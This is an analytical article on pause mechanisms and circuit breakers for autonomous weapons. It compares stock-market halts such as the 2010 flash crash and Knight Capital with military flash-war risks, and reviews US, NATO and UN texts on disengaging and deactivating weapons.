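# Circuit breakers and pause mechanisms for machine-speed military operations

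## What a pause mechanism for fighting machines is

A pause mechanism is a rule or device that stops some or all of a military force's attacks for a limited time. Stock exchanges have long halted trading in a similar way when prices move too fast. Since about 2015, several writers on military technology have suggested applying the idea to autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. They argue that if two opposing forces rely on automated systems, the systems may react to each other many times before any commander understands that an exchange of fire has begun. A pause would give commanders time to find out what happened and decide whether to go on.

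This can go wrong without any malfunction. Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*, an article from April 2015, describes two Amazon booksellers whose programs priced the same book on fly genetics. One program always set its price at 1.27059 times its rival's, and the other always set its price at 0.9983 times the first's. Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.27, enough to take a $100 book past $23 million in a little over fifty rounds. In April 2011 the price passed $23.6 million, even though both programs had followed their instructions exactly.

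In the article's military version, which takes place on computer networks, one country breaks into another's systems to steal information. The victim's automatic defences trace the intrusion and strike back, the intruder's own defences respond, and once the volume of attacks passes a preset threshold, the retaliation spreads to new networks. The article calls this a "flash war", a rapid, unintended escalation caused by opposing automated systems reacting to each other. The name plays on the "flash crash" of May 2010, when interacting trading programs helped push US share prices down nearly 10 percent within minutes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws the same comparison ten years after the article.

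It is still a comparison. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) knew of no accidental war, although they point to historical cases of unintended escalation. They argue that automation might make such cases worse. In a "tightly coupled" system, one action directly causes the next, with little slack in which a person could notice and step in. Automation tightens the coupling and speeds up the actions. On this account, a pause deliberately restores slack.

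### Autonomous weapons, machine speed and human control

Definitions of an autonomous weapon differ in wording more than in substance. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), describes weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. The UN's expert group, in its provisional *Rolling text* (2025), adds identifying a target. It is harder to settle how much a person can specify in advance before a weapon stops counting as autonomous. According to a UN transcript of its proceedings, the group understands the definition to include a system that itself determines what to attack within a category of targets. A boat programmed to attack any vessel that opens fire would therefore count, even though a person set that rule.

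Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on autonomy in weapons, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. His example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships. If more missiles are coming in than the crew can handle, an operator switches on an algorithm that finds and shoots at them by itself. It is less certain whether a fully autonomous weapon has killed anyone in battle. According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026), a briefing from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, states and manufacturers seem unwilling to say whether the suspected cases qualify.

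Machine speed means action and reaction faster than a person can follow and correct. The pace varies with the kind of fighting. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that Russian cyberattacks have taken down Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds. Missiles might take 20 minutes to arrive, and an exchange of salvos might last several hours. Scharre expects large-scale combat to outpace humans in perhaps 30 or 40 years, and much sooner in cyberspace. If his timings are right, there is some time for a pause between long-range salvos, but almost none on a network or between boats a few hundred metres apart.

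Horowitz and colleagues distinguish the two usual ways of keeping a person in control: a human "in the loop", whose positive input the system needs, and a human "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. If the person does nothing, perhaps because an enemy has jammed the radio link or because he is still reading the screen, a weapon that needs approval for each attack holds its fire, while one that he can only veto shoots. The veto's usefulness therefore depends on how much time he has to use it.

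Requiring human approval has its own weakness, because a person can approve an action without judging it. In 2003 the crews of US Patriot air-defence batteries had final authority over each launch but still shot down two friendly aircraft, because they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar systems. Time pressure makes this worse. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton expect that commanders with only minutes to answer an apparent invasion would rely on the machine's recommendation and reduce their own judgment to a procedural step. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign against Iran, has said that AI tools cut processes of hours or days to seconds and that humans will always make the final decisions.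 Both statements can be true, but neither specifies how long the human had to decide.

A pause mechanism changes what weapons do by default. Until it is triggered, the weapons may fire unless someone objects. It then makes them hold fire, and in the strictest designs they must do so until someone approves.

### Two fleets in a strait

In a hypothetical case, two states, A and B, each keep 100 armed uncrewed boats in a disputed strait. Each boat carries four munitions, so each side has 400. The boats on both sides return fire within two seconds. A human review, in which officers establish why a boat fired and decide what to do about it, takes ten minutes.

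Suppose one of A's boats fires by mistake and every shot draws one shot in return. The two fleets will have fired about 300 times by the end of the review. If every shot instead draws two in return, the volleys grow from one to two to four to eight, and both fleets use up all 800 munitions in about twenty seconds, ignoring boats that sink. Losses and missed detections would slow this in practice, but they would have to slow it thirtyfold for the officers to finish their review in time. An officer with a veto over the whole fleet could stop the exchange only by acting within seconds, on almost no information.

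### Four families of mechanism

*Automatic pauses*, or circuit breakers, stop or restrict activity when a measured condition, the trigger, crosses a threshold set in advance, without anyone having to notice. A could program its fleet to cease fire after firing 20 munitions in any one minute. In the doubling exchange this would take effect eight seconds after the first shot, with 380 of A's munitions unused. A breaker can also act on a single engagement. A Belfer Center paper describes automated warning systems that can pause an engagement when they detect risk factors such as passing civilians or the symbols on a humanitarian site. Brown, Gould and Hamilton want a much larger breaker, covering all autonomous weapons and AI decision-support systems in a conflict and set off by an "escalation metric" that combines several measures of how fast the fighting is growing. Their breaker would pause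 or scale back offensive action but leave surveillance running, so that commanders could still see what was happening.

*Rate limits* slow the fighting without stopping it by capping how many actions of a given kind a system may take in a given time. If each of A's boats may fire only one munition every ten minutes, A will have fired at most 100 of its 400 munitions when the review ends, whatever B does. The obvious objection is that the cap also applies when the attack is real. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that a speed limit on warfare "seems like an appealing idea", but that he did not know how to bring one about in practice.

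*Re-authorization* governs how attacks resume. After an unexpected event, the weapons wait for a new human decision, however long it takes. The event could be a burst of firing, but a boat might also lose its link to headquarters or meet a vessel it cannot classify. The argument for this family of mechanisms is that people may know relevant things that are not in the system's data. In September 1983 a new Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction, partly because he distrusted the new equipment and partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. Both reasons came from outside the system's data. A timer that restarted A's boats after ten minutes would add no such knowledge, and might restart the same exchange.

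In a *mutual stand-down*, both forces stop. They may do so because a treaty commits them to the same trigger, or because one sends a stand-down signal (a message or visible sign that it is pausing) and the other does the same. The receiving force must be able to recognise the signal at machine speed and have some reason to believe it.

These families of mechanisms are easy to combine. A circuit breaker can start a pause that only re-authorization can end, and a rate limit can reduce the damage done before the breaker trips.

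### Acting alone and acting together

A can build a circuit breaker, a rate limit or a re-authorization rule into its own boats without asking B. It needs B's cooperation for a stand-down, and for the kind of circuit breaker that Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose, which is meant to work on all sides at once. Anyone judging a proposal should settle early whether it is one-sided or mutual, because the two versions of the same device can have quite different effects.

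If A stops alone, the result depends on how B has programmed its fleet. If B's boats fire only when fired upon, the exchange ends once they have answered A's last shots. If they keep attacking any hostile vessel within reach, they have ten minutes to attack a fleet that will not shoot back. This interval is the exploitable window, the time during a pause in which the other side can gain a military advantage. A cannot inspect B's software, so it may not know which case it faces until it has stopped.

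According to Defense One, human operators would face a prisoner's dilemma even if they caught the cyber exchange early. Each side would do better for itself by fighting on, although both would be better off if both stopped. Without trust or some means of enforcement, the country that stopped first would be very vulnerable.

Exchanges escape the dilemma because the exchange, not any individual trader, halts the market. Brown, Gould and Hamilton accept that combat has no such central authority and that an ordinary circuit breaker is therefore impractical there. They propose a treaty that would require the same breaker in every party's systems. They cite as a precedent the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the ban on those weapons. The precedent seems weaker than they suggest, because inspectors can count chemical munitions, while a breaker consists largely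 of software that its owner can change overnight. Scharre made much the same point to 80,000 Hours about promises to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches. He said that other states can count missile silos, but checking such a promise would require access to software and operating practices that no nuclear power will open to a rival.

Brown, Gould and Hamilton address the objection that an aggressor might get what it wants while staying below the threshold. They would refine the metric to detect subtler aggression and allow defenders a proportionate response. The second remedy is awkward in the strait, because every shot after the first is a response and each fleet would call its own shots defensive. A much safer exception would let defenders shoot down incoming munitions but not fire at the boats that launched them. The three also accept that a defender may suffer some short-term tactical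 defeats because of a pause. They think this is worth it to keep a skirmish from becoming a war, though a government that expected to be the defender might disagree.

### The proposal since 2015

The 2015 article argued that a person kept in the loop, a "human circuit breaker", could shut an operation down before it ran out of control, much as the new market rules halted trading automatically. It did not propose an automatic device for weapons. Scharre emphasized the device in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), writing that regulators can take a stock offline if its price moves too quickly, "but battlefields lack these fail-safes". Brown, Gould and Hamilton, writing during the second Trump administration, outlined a treaty to provide the missing fail-safe.

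Scharre has not become more hopeful. In the 80,000 Hours interview, held after the American and Chinese presidents had endorsed human control over nuclear weapons in November 2024, he returned to the trading halts and said, "There's no good way to do that in warfare." He objects that there is no way to call a timeout in a war. This applies mainly to mutual pauses and leaves open what a force might sensibly build into its own weapons.

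No government has announced a mutual pause mechanism for autonomous weapons, and none appears to be in service. Apart from proposals for an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, diplomats have mostly discussed ways for officials to talk to each other. In a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a US–Chinese military hotline for AI incidents, but according to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*, neither government has formally adopted the experts' recommendations. Presidents Trump and Xi have since agreed to set up a communication channel and a dialogue on AI development, as Common Dreams' *When AI Takes Control of Weapons Systems* reports. Such a channel might help establish who fired first and whether they meant to, but it would not stop a boat from firing, and in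 the strait the munitions could be used up before anyone placed a call.

The wider negotiations on autonomous weapons have not produced an obligation to pause either. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave their expert group two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The states did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, and the group has yet to recommend what legal force the instrument should have.

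## How stock exchanges halt trading, and what carries over to war

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The case for a military circuit breaker relies heavily on what happened in the New York and Chicago markets on the afternoon of May 6, 2010. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs the events. The main share indices had already lost over 4 percent that day, amid worries about European debt, when they fell another 5 to 6 percent in a few minutes. The often-quoted fall of nearly 10 percent combines the two declines.

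The trouble began with the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. By 2:30 p.m. the standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. Two minutes later a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The company set a target rate of 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

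High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought the first contracts the fund sold. They seldom hold more than three or four thousand contracts, so at 2:41 they began selling too. In the next four minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The program had a speed limit, according to the CFTC and SEC staffs, though Defense One says it was told to sell as fast as possible. In the staffs' account, the limit rose with the volume of trading, which the program was helping to increase. A cap on a boat's rate of fire would fail in the same way if its designers defined it as a share of all the firing nearby.

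Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 the high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, largely among themselves, but increased their total holdings by only about 200. Standing offers to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level, and the price dropped 1.7 percent in 15 seconds.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, called Stop Logic, paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Stop Logic acts when pending stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level, are about to trigger one another and push the price outside a preset range. During the pause traders could still enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange matched none of them. Some of the selling pressure eased and buyers came back. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

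The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, so the pause did not remove the original cause. It seems to have interrupted everyone else's reactions long enough for buyers to return. The regulators' staffs credited the pause with this, though nobody can test what would have happened without it.

The five-second pause covered only the futures. Individual shares had a second crisis at about 2:45, when many dealers' systems paused automatically because prices had moved past preset limits. The dealers then had to work out whether their data were wrong, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they had not heard about. A significant number withdrew from the market. Others switched to manual trading, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could keep up with only some of their shares. Orders to sell reached "stub quotes", placeholder prices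 that dealers post only because the rules require a quote. Some shares changed hands for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by 3:00.

Each dealer had a sensible reason to pause, but everyone else relied on the dealers as a group to buy. The same problem could arise in a navy if all of A's escort boats carry the same breaker and the same false reading trips it, because the ships behind them would lose their protection at once.

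### Halting a whole market, or one share

The United States introduced market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the 1987 crash. They did not trigger on 6 May 2010 because the market fell 9 percent, short of the lowest threshold of 10 percent. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022), the order that made the present rules permanent, gives the history of the thresholds.

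| Approved | Fall that halts trading | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points on the Dow Jones index (then 12 and 19 percent) | 1 hour; 2 hours |
| 1996 | The same points (by then 4.5 and 7 percent) | 30 minutes; 1 hour |
| 1997 | 350 and 550 points | 30 minutes; 1 hour |
| 1998 | 10, 20 and 30 percent | Up to the rest of the day, depending on the hour |
| 2012 | 7, 13 and 20 percent on the S&P 500 | 15 minutes at the first two; the rest of the day at the third |

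The early rules set thresholds in points, so as share prices rose, each threshold represented a smaller percentage fall. The breaker first tripped on 27 October 1997, after a fall of about 4.5 percent, which the industry later thought too small to justify a halt. When trading reopened 30 minutes later, the market quickly fell to the second threshold. A military threshold of 20 munitions a minute would likewise become too low as fleets grew.

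Regulators now measure each fall against the previous day's close. According to the New York Stock Exchange, a fall of 7 or 13 percent between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. stops trading for at least 15 minutes. A fall of 20 percent at any hour closes the market.

Individual shares have their own rules. Soon after the 2010 crash, regulators tried out a five-minute pause for certain shares, triggered when a share's price moved 10 percent within five minutes. The pause could begin only after the bad trades had happened. The system that replaced it, "limit up–limit down", sets a moving band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes, and exchanges refuse to execute trades outside it. For most large companies, the band normally extends 5 percent either way. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

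The band blocks only extreme trades and lets ordinary ones continue, and trading pauses only if the pressure on the price persists. A weapon designer could copy this by forbidding certain escalatory actions outright, such as attacks beyond a given distance from the first clash, and requiring a full stop only if the fighting continues anyway.

### Knight Capital and the controls inside a firm

Under a rule the SEC adopted in November 2010, US brokers must also protect the market from their own trading systems by using pre-trade limits. These automatic checks block an order before it reaches the market if it is evidently mistaken or would take the firm past a preset amount of capital. A kill switch is a cruder control that cuts a trading system off from the market altogether.

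Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lacked adequate versions of both on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician installing new software on eight servers missed one. That server still held an old function, out of use since 2003, and the new software reused the setting that had once switched it on. The old function no longer detected when a customer's order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into some 4 million trades. Knight acquired unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion and lost more than $460 million.

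Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails naming the old function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. At that morning's average pace, Knight would have taken on $2 million of new positions in less than a second. Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could stop an order, and the monitoring screen did not display it, so an employee had to know the limit, notice the breach and find the source.

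Knight's engineers tried to repair the system while it was still trading. One of their fixes removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which then began running the old function too. The SEC faulted Knight for having no procedure to halt the system when its output became abnormal, and no clear guidance on when staff should disconnect it. A firm rule to disconnect first and diagnose afterwards would have saved more money than the engineers' attempts to understand the fault.

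The order also notes that Knight could have compared the orders leaving its system with those entering it. The equivalent on A's boats would compare munitions fired with engagements a commander had authorized, and block further launches when the numbers no longer matched. A could build this without B's consent, and it would work for faults nobody had predicted. It would be less useful if the commander had authorized the boats to return fire at will, because every shot in an escalating exchange would then count as authorized.

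### How the halts have performed

On 24 August 2015 US shares fell steeply at the opening, after heavy losses in China. The single-stock rules triggered nearly 1,300 pauses in some 470 shares and funds that day. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and trade like shares. Dealers price these funds from the shares they hold, so when some of those shares were paused or not yet open, dealers could not tell what the funds were worth, and many funds fell far below the value of their holdings. Several paused, reopened and paused again. The market as a whole never reached the 7 percent threshold, so there was no general halt.

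Pausing one part of a connected system can thus cut off information that other parts need. If the rest of A's fleet relies on sensor reports from the forward boats to tell friend from enemy, pausing those boats might leave it unable to do so. This is a good reason to let surveillance run during a pause, as the proposed treaty breaker would.

Exchanges first used the 2012 market-wide halt rules in March 2020, when the pandemic drove the market down 7 percent on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. The halting mechanism worked. Before each halt, the exchanges opened a conference call with each other and the regulators. All of the more than 9,000 listed shares stopped trading in time, and all had reopened within half an hour of the halt's end. But the exchanges had to void about 5,000 options trades made after the halts began, and about 4,400 futures and futures options traded for another minute.

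The New York Stock Exchange concluded that the halts calmed investors, but the SEC called the evidence inconclusive, for two reasons that seem sound. Three of the four halts came at the start of the day, so there was no earlier trading to compare with, and share prices usually become less volatile as the morning goes on. On all four days the market fell further after reopening, to 8.01, 9.58, 12.18 and 9.83 percent below the previous close. The SEC still accepted that the halts had caused no apparent harm.

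Two other studies of the same halts also differ. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group over the same period. It finds that the halts made prices more volatile immediately after reopening and widened the gap between buying and selling prices. They also increased trading, especially purchases of the shares that had suffered most. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, from the exchanges' own industry body, finds that on average returns stabilized, trading became cheaper and selling pressure eased. Both sets of findings could hold if market conditions are poor in the first minutes after a halt and improve later. Still, both studies rest on four halts within ten days, during a crisis in which central banks and governments were also acting.

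China's experience was much worse. Its market-wide breaker took effect at the start of January 2016, halting trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5 percent and closing it for the day at 7 percent. The market hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January. The second time, it fell the remaining two percentage points within a couple of minutes after the halt ended, and trading closed for the day within half an hour of the opening. The regulator suspended the breaker the next day.

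### The magnet effect

The usual explanation for the Chinese failure is the magnet effect: traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it, and so bring it about. Suppose a trader can sell now, at a price slightly worse than he would like, or wait and risk a halt. Let *c* be the cost of selling early, *L* the loss he expects if a halt traps him, and *p* the probability of a halt. He sells now if

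*p* × *L* > *c*.

If selling early costs a trader 0.5 percent of his holding and being trapped by a halt costs 5 percent, he sells once he thinks the chance of a halt is above 10 percent. His sale pushes the price closer to the threshold, which makes other traders think a halt is more likely and leads more of them to sell. In China, the second threshold was only two percentage points below the first and closed the market for the day, so when trading resumed after the first halt, both the chance of another halt and the loss from being trapped were high.

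A theory that the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy credits to Greenwald and Stein (1991) also supports circuit breakers. In a fast-moving market a buyer cannot tell what price his order will get, so he stays away even when shares look cheap. A halt lets him see the orders that have accumulated and name a price. A trader who expects this has less reason to rush, because he may get a better price at the reopening than during the panic. The five-second pause of 2010 fits this theory well.

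Tests of the magnet effect have had mixed results. Clapham's *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (2018) examined 3,271 short pauses on two large European trading venues. Trading slowed as prices approached the trigger, whereas a magnet effect should have made it faster and more aggressive. The exchange industry's study of March 2020 similarly found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts.

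By contrast, research on trading in New York in October 1997 found behaviour consistent with a magnet effect. MIT Sloan describes a more recent study that used individual E-mini transactions from 2013 to 2020 to track how returns, volatility and unusual volume changed with the market's distance from its nearest threshold. The results broadly agreed with a model in which the breaker itself makes prices more volatile as the market nears the threshold. In 2016 a subcommittee advising the SEC recommended raising the first US threshold from 7 to 10 percent out of concern over the Chinese evidence, but the SEC left it at 7 percent.

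The March 2020 data cannot settle whether the 7 percent trigger had a magnet effect. The Golub Center observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold, but a market that is crashing for other reasons will look like that too. The exchanges' working group argued against a magnet effect on the grounds that the market kept falling after it reopened, so it was heading for a level unrelated to the trigger. This is suggestive at most, because the trigger could have sped up a fall that was going to happen anyway. Between the introduction of the single-stock bands and the working group's study, the market had fallen 6 percent or more on only five days, and on four of them it reached 7 percent.

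The length of the halt probably explains part of the disagreement. Clapham argues that the European pauses were long by the standards of high-frequency trading, but a trader caught in a short pause still loses much less than one shut out until the next day. His *L* is small, so he has little reason to rush to trade before the halt. If so, the risk of a magnet effect is modest when pauses are short and thresholds are well separated, and serious when pauses are long and traders know that a second threshold is close to the first.

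### From the exchange to the strait

An exchange can halt trading because no trade happens until its computers match a buyer with a seller. War has no operator with that control, as Brown, Gould and Hamilton concede in their Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law article. Even the market halts of March 2020 required several exchanges to act together, which they could do because they shared a rule and a regulator.

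The comparison is much closer within one force. A's commanders own every launcher in their fleet and can make each launch depend on a permission they control. They are in the same position as Knight and can avoid its mistakes without negotiating with anyone. A firm's internal controls therefore carry over to war far better than the market-wide halt that the proposals usually cite.

Traders also agree on the measure, because anyone can look up the S&P 500 and its previous close. Even so, regulators had to revise the thresholds three times, and in 2010 the first threshold was one percentage point too high for the crash to trigger it. A and B would have only their own sensors and their own accounts of who fired first, and each would have reasons to conceal its losses. A mutual breaker would need an escalation metric that both sides accept, as traders accept the index.

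Stopping everyone at once is hard even on a network that nobody is attacking. Some futures traded for a minute after the 2020 halts began, three times as long as the doubling exchange of fire in the strait took to use up all 800 munitions. Jamming could prevent a halt order from reaching a boat, and a munition already in flight may have no way to receive one. A boat that keeps its own count and threshold avoids the delay, but it has information only about its own part of the fight.

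Markets can also undo some of the harm that a halt comes too late to prevent. After the 2010 crash, the exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades, all at prices at least 60 percent away from those of 2:40 p.m. Cancellation has limits, as Knight's losses showed, but it lets regulators set thresholds fairly high and reverse some of the bad trades made before a halt. The sinking of a ship can't be reversed, so a military breaker would have to trip earlier to offer the same protection, and would therefore trip unnecessarily more often.

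The last difference between markets and war is what the participants want. Traders compete, but nearly all of them need the market to keep working. Brown, Gould and Hamilton argue that circuit breakers strengthened American finance by reassuring investors, and they expect commanders to trust AI systems more if similar controls exist. That is plausible for a commander's own weapons. But an enemy may not care whether anyone else's system survives, and may see a halt as an opportunity to act.

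This could make the magnet effect stronger in war than the market studies suggest. For a commander, *L* includes the boats, and the munitions aboard them, that he may lose while his own weapons are paused. If he doubts that the enemy will stop too, he has good reason to fire before the pause stops him. The traders in Clapham's sample had no such worry, because the halt applied to everyone trading the same share on that venue.

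## What states already require: the ability to disengage and deactivate

A government can put an off switch on its own weapons without an enemy's consent, and since 2020 many governments have endorsed the idea. It appears in statements of principle, a Pentagon directive and drafts of international rules. To judge these texts as pause mechanisms, readers need to know who must be able to stop the weapon, how quickly, after what event, and what proof there is that the stop will work.

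### Principles on military AI

The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. The "Governable" principle requires it to build systems with the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Disengaging a weapon roughly means stopping what it is doing, and deactivating it means switching it off. The principle does not define either word or specify who controls the switch and how fast it must work.

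An earlier version of the principle was closer to a circuit breaker. In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, recommended "human or automated" disengagement of systems that showed "unintended escalatory or other behavior". The Pentagon's final wording dropped both the automatic option and the mention of escalation. An automatic cut-off would still satisfy the principle, but so would a manual one, even if operators failed to use it in time.

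NATO followed in October 2021 with six principles, which call for "the ability to take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation of systems", when AI behaves in unintended ways. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and more than 50 states later endorsed, calls for an ability to respond, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". Neither text is legally binding. The Pentagon had made deactivation one of two required abilities, but both texts give it only as an example of what a state might do, so a state could argue that a boat that only alerts its operator meets the declaration.

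All three duties apply when a system shows unintended behaviour, and in a flash war that condition matters more than the wording of the remedy. In the strait, A's first boat meets the condition when it fires by mistake, but every later shot is return fire, as both sides programmed. The two booksellers' programs also worked as intended. A sensible commander would read "behaviour" to include what the whole fleet is doing, but the principles don't require that reading. Software that checks each boat for faults would find 99 of them working properly.

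### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's rules for weapons are firmer. The department issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. As a general standard, it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani's *Human Responsibility Retained* (Lieber Institute, 2026) explains that the United States deliberately keeps the meaning of "appropriate" flexible. A system defending against drones may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition (a weapon that circles until it finds a target) used in a crowded city.

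The directive is more exact about how an engagement ends. Testing must show that a weapon completes its engagements within a period and an area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't do so, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator before continuing. Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off. The operator of an "operator-supervised" weapon, such as the Phalanx, must also be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

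The rule on time and place works as a circuit breaker, but how much it helps depends on the limits. If A's commander gives his boats an hour and the whole strait, they will use up their munitions long before they reach either limit. With a limit of ten seconds, A's boats would fire 21 munitions in the doubling exchange and have 379 left.

That result assumes the ten seconds cover the whole exchange. The directive's limits apply to each engagement, and a designer could count every return shot as a new one. A boat that detects an attacker, fires once and finishes within two seconds would comply, and could then do it again. The directive doesn't limit the number of engagements or the fleet's total fire. To use the rule as a pause, a force should therefore start one clock for the whole fleet at the first shot and allow only a human order to reset it.

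Asking for operator input does not guarantee much thought either. Mako and Al-Thani point to Lavender, an Israeli system that listed people in Gaza as possible targets. Operators often spent only about twenty seconds on a target before authorizing a strike. In the strait, a check of that length would finish about when the munitions ran out.

In May 2026, the two authors still described the 2023 directive as the foundation of the US approach. But the directive is a policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress or an ally. They also recount how the Pentagon, in a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, resisted extra contractual restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and insisted on "any lawful use". The Pentagon's later agreement with OpenAI referred to existing policy on human control, and a supplier that relies on such a clause depends on a policy its customer can change.

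### What the UN expert group considered

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, bans or restricts specific kinds of weapons. From 2024 to 2026, its expert group worked on "elements of an instrument", the possible content of an agreement whose legal force states would decide later. The convention's 128 parties agreed on the elements on the night of 4 September 2026, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026).

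The drafts covered how to stop a weapon in more detail than the AI principles had. Under the December 2025 text by the expert group (GGE on LAWS), states should ensure that weapons can be "deactivated in a timely manner" and/or can destroy, deactivate or neutralize themselves. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that shuts itself down would not also need an operator's switch. Another clause would restrict the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements a weapon may undertake autonomously.

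The limit on the number of engagements is the closest thing to a rate limit in these texts. Allowing each boat one engagement, with one munition, before a new human order would cap A's fire at 100 munitions. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, listed this limit and the ability to deactivate among the points to keep. The chair's new proposals that week omitted the limit. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate, records that Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked for its return, with the Red Cross's support.

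The Red Cross delegate also argued that the control measures were already a minimum and could not be made optional as well. The delegate explained that they set no maximum area or period for a weapon's operation, and that some used the word "can", which meant a user had to be able to take a step but did not necessarily have to take it. The December clause on deactivation is worded the same way. Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "can limit" would turn essential safeguards into options, while Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations.

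Singapore objected to a proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation, because incoming threats may reach an air-defence system within seconds, too soon for anyone to intervene meaningfully. This is a good argument against relying on a supervisor's veto, but not against setting a threshold beforehand. An automatic breaker would also fit the views of Britain and the Red Cross. Britain observed that human mechanisms were only one part of the controls a force may need. The Red Cross held that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, not necessarily the weapon itself.

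The text kept changing until the end. Another United Nations transcript records that, on the Thursday of the final week, the chair explained that a duty to ensure understanding of these weapons had become a duty to ensure that they "can be understood", because understanding is difficult to ensure. The change survived into the adopted report, which he presented at a later session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He listed it there alongside a requirement of control and human judgment and measures for exercising them. At the same session, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought in deletions and "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. The December clauses on deactivation and engagement counts therefore show what states discussed, but cannot be assumed to match the adopted wording.

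Shortly before the adoption, according to the UN transcript, Türkiye said that the elements create no new legal obligations and do not require constant direct human control. It also understood one control measure to permit autonomous functions within limits a person had authorized earlier, "including for self-protection". On this reading, the measure would let the boats in the strait, which return fire to protect themselves, keep firing until the exchange ended, on authority their commanders gave before the first shot.

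### Why an off switch is not a pause

The table compares the texts. Its last row is the December draft, whose clauses may differ from those the group adopted.

| Text | Who or what must be able to stop the weapon | How quickly | After what event | Proof that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI principles, 2020 | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unintended behaviour | Testing throughout the system's life |
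| NATO principles, 2021 | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unintended behaviour | Testing, including NATO or national certification |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unintended behaviour | Testing, and monitoring of safety features in systems that keep learning |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | The weapon itself, and trained operators | Within the intended period; under supervision, before "unacceptable" damage | The weapon cannot finish within its limits, or an operator intervenes | Testing and review within the Pentagon |
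| UN draft, December 2025 | Unspecified; the weapon may do it itself | "In a timely manner" | Unspecified | National testing and legal review |

The state that owns the weapon keeps all the proof in the last column. That proof is useful to its own commanders, just as a proper test would have shown Knight Capital that its limit could not stop an order. But an enemy sees none of these tests. Türkiye also insisted that states should not read the UN report as requiring them to share source code, which B would have to inspect to find out whether A's boats really stop.

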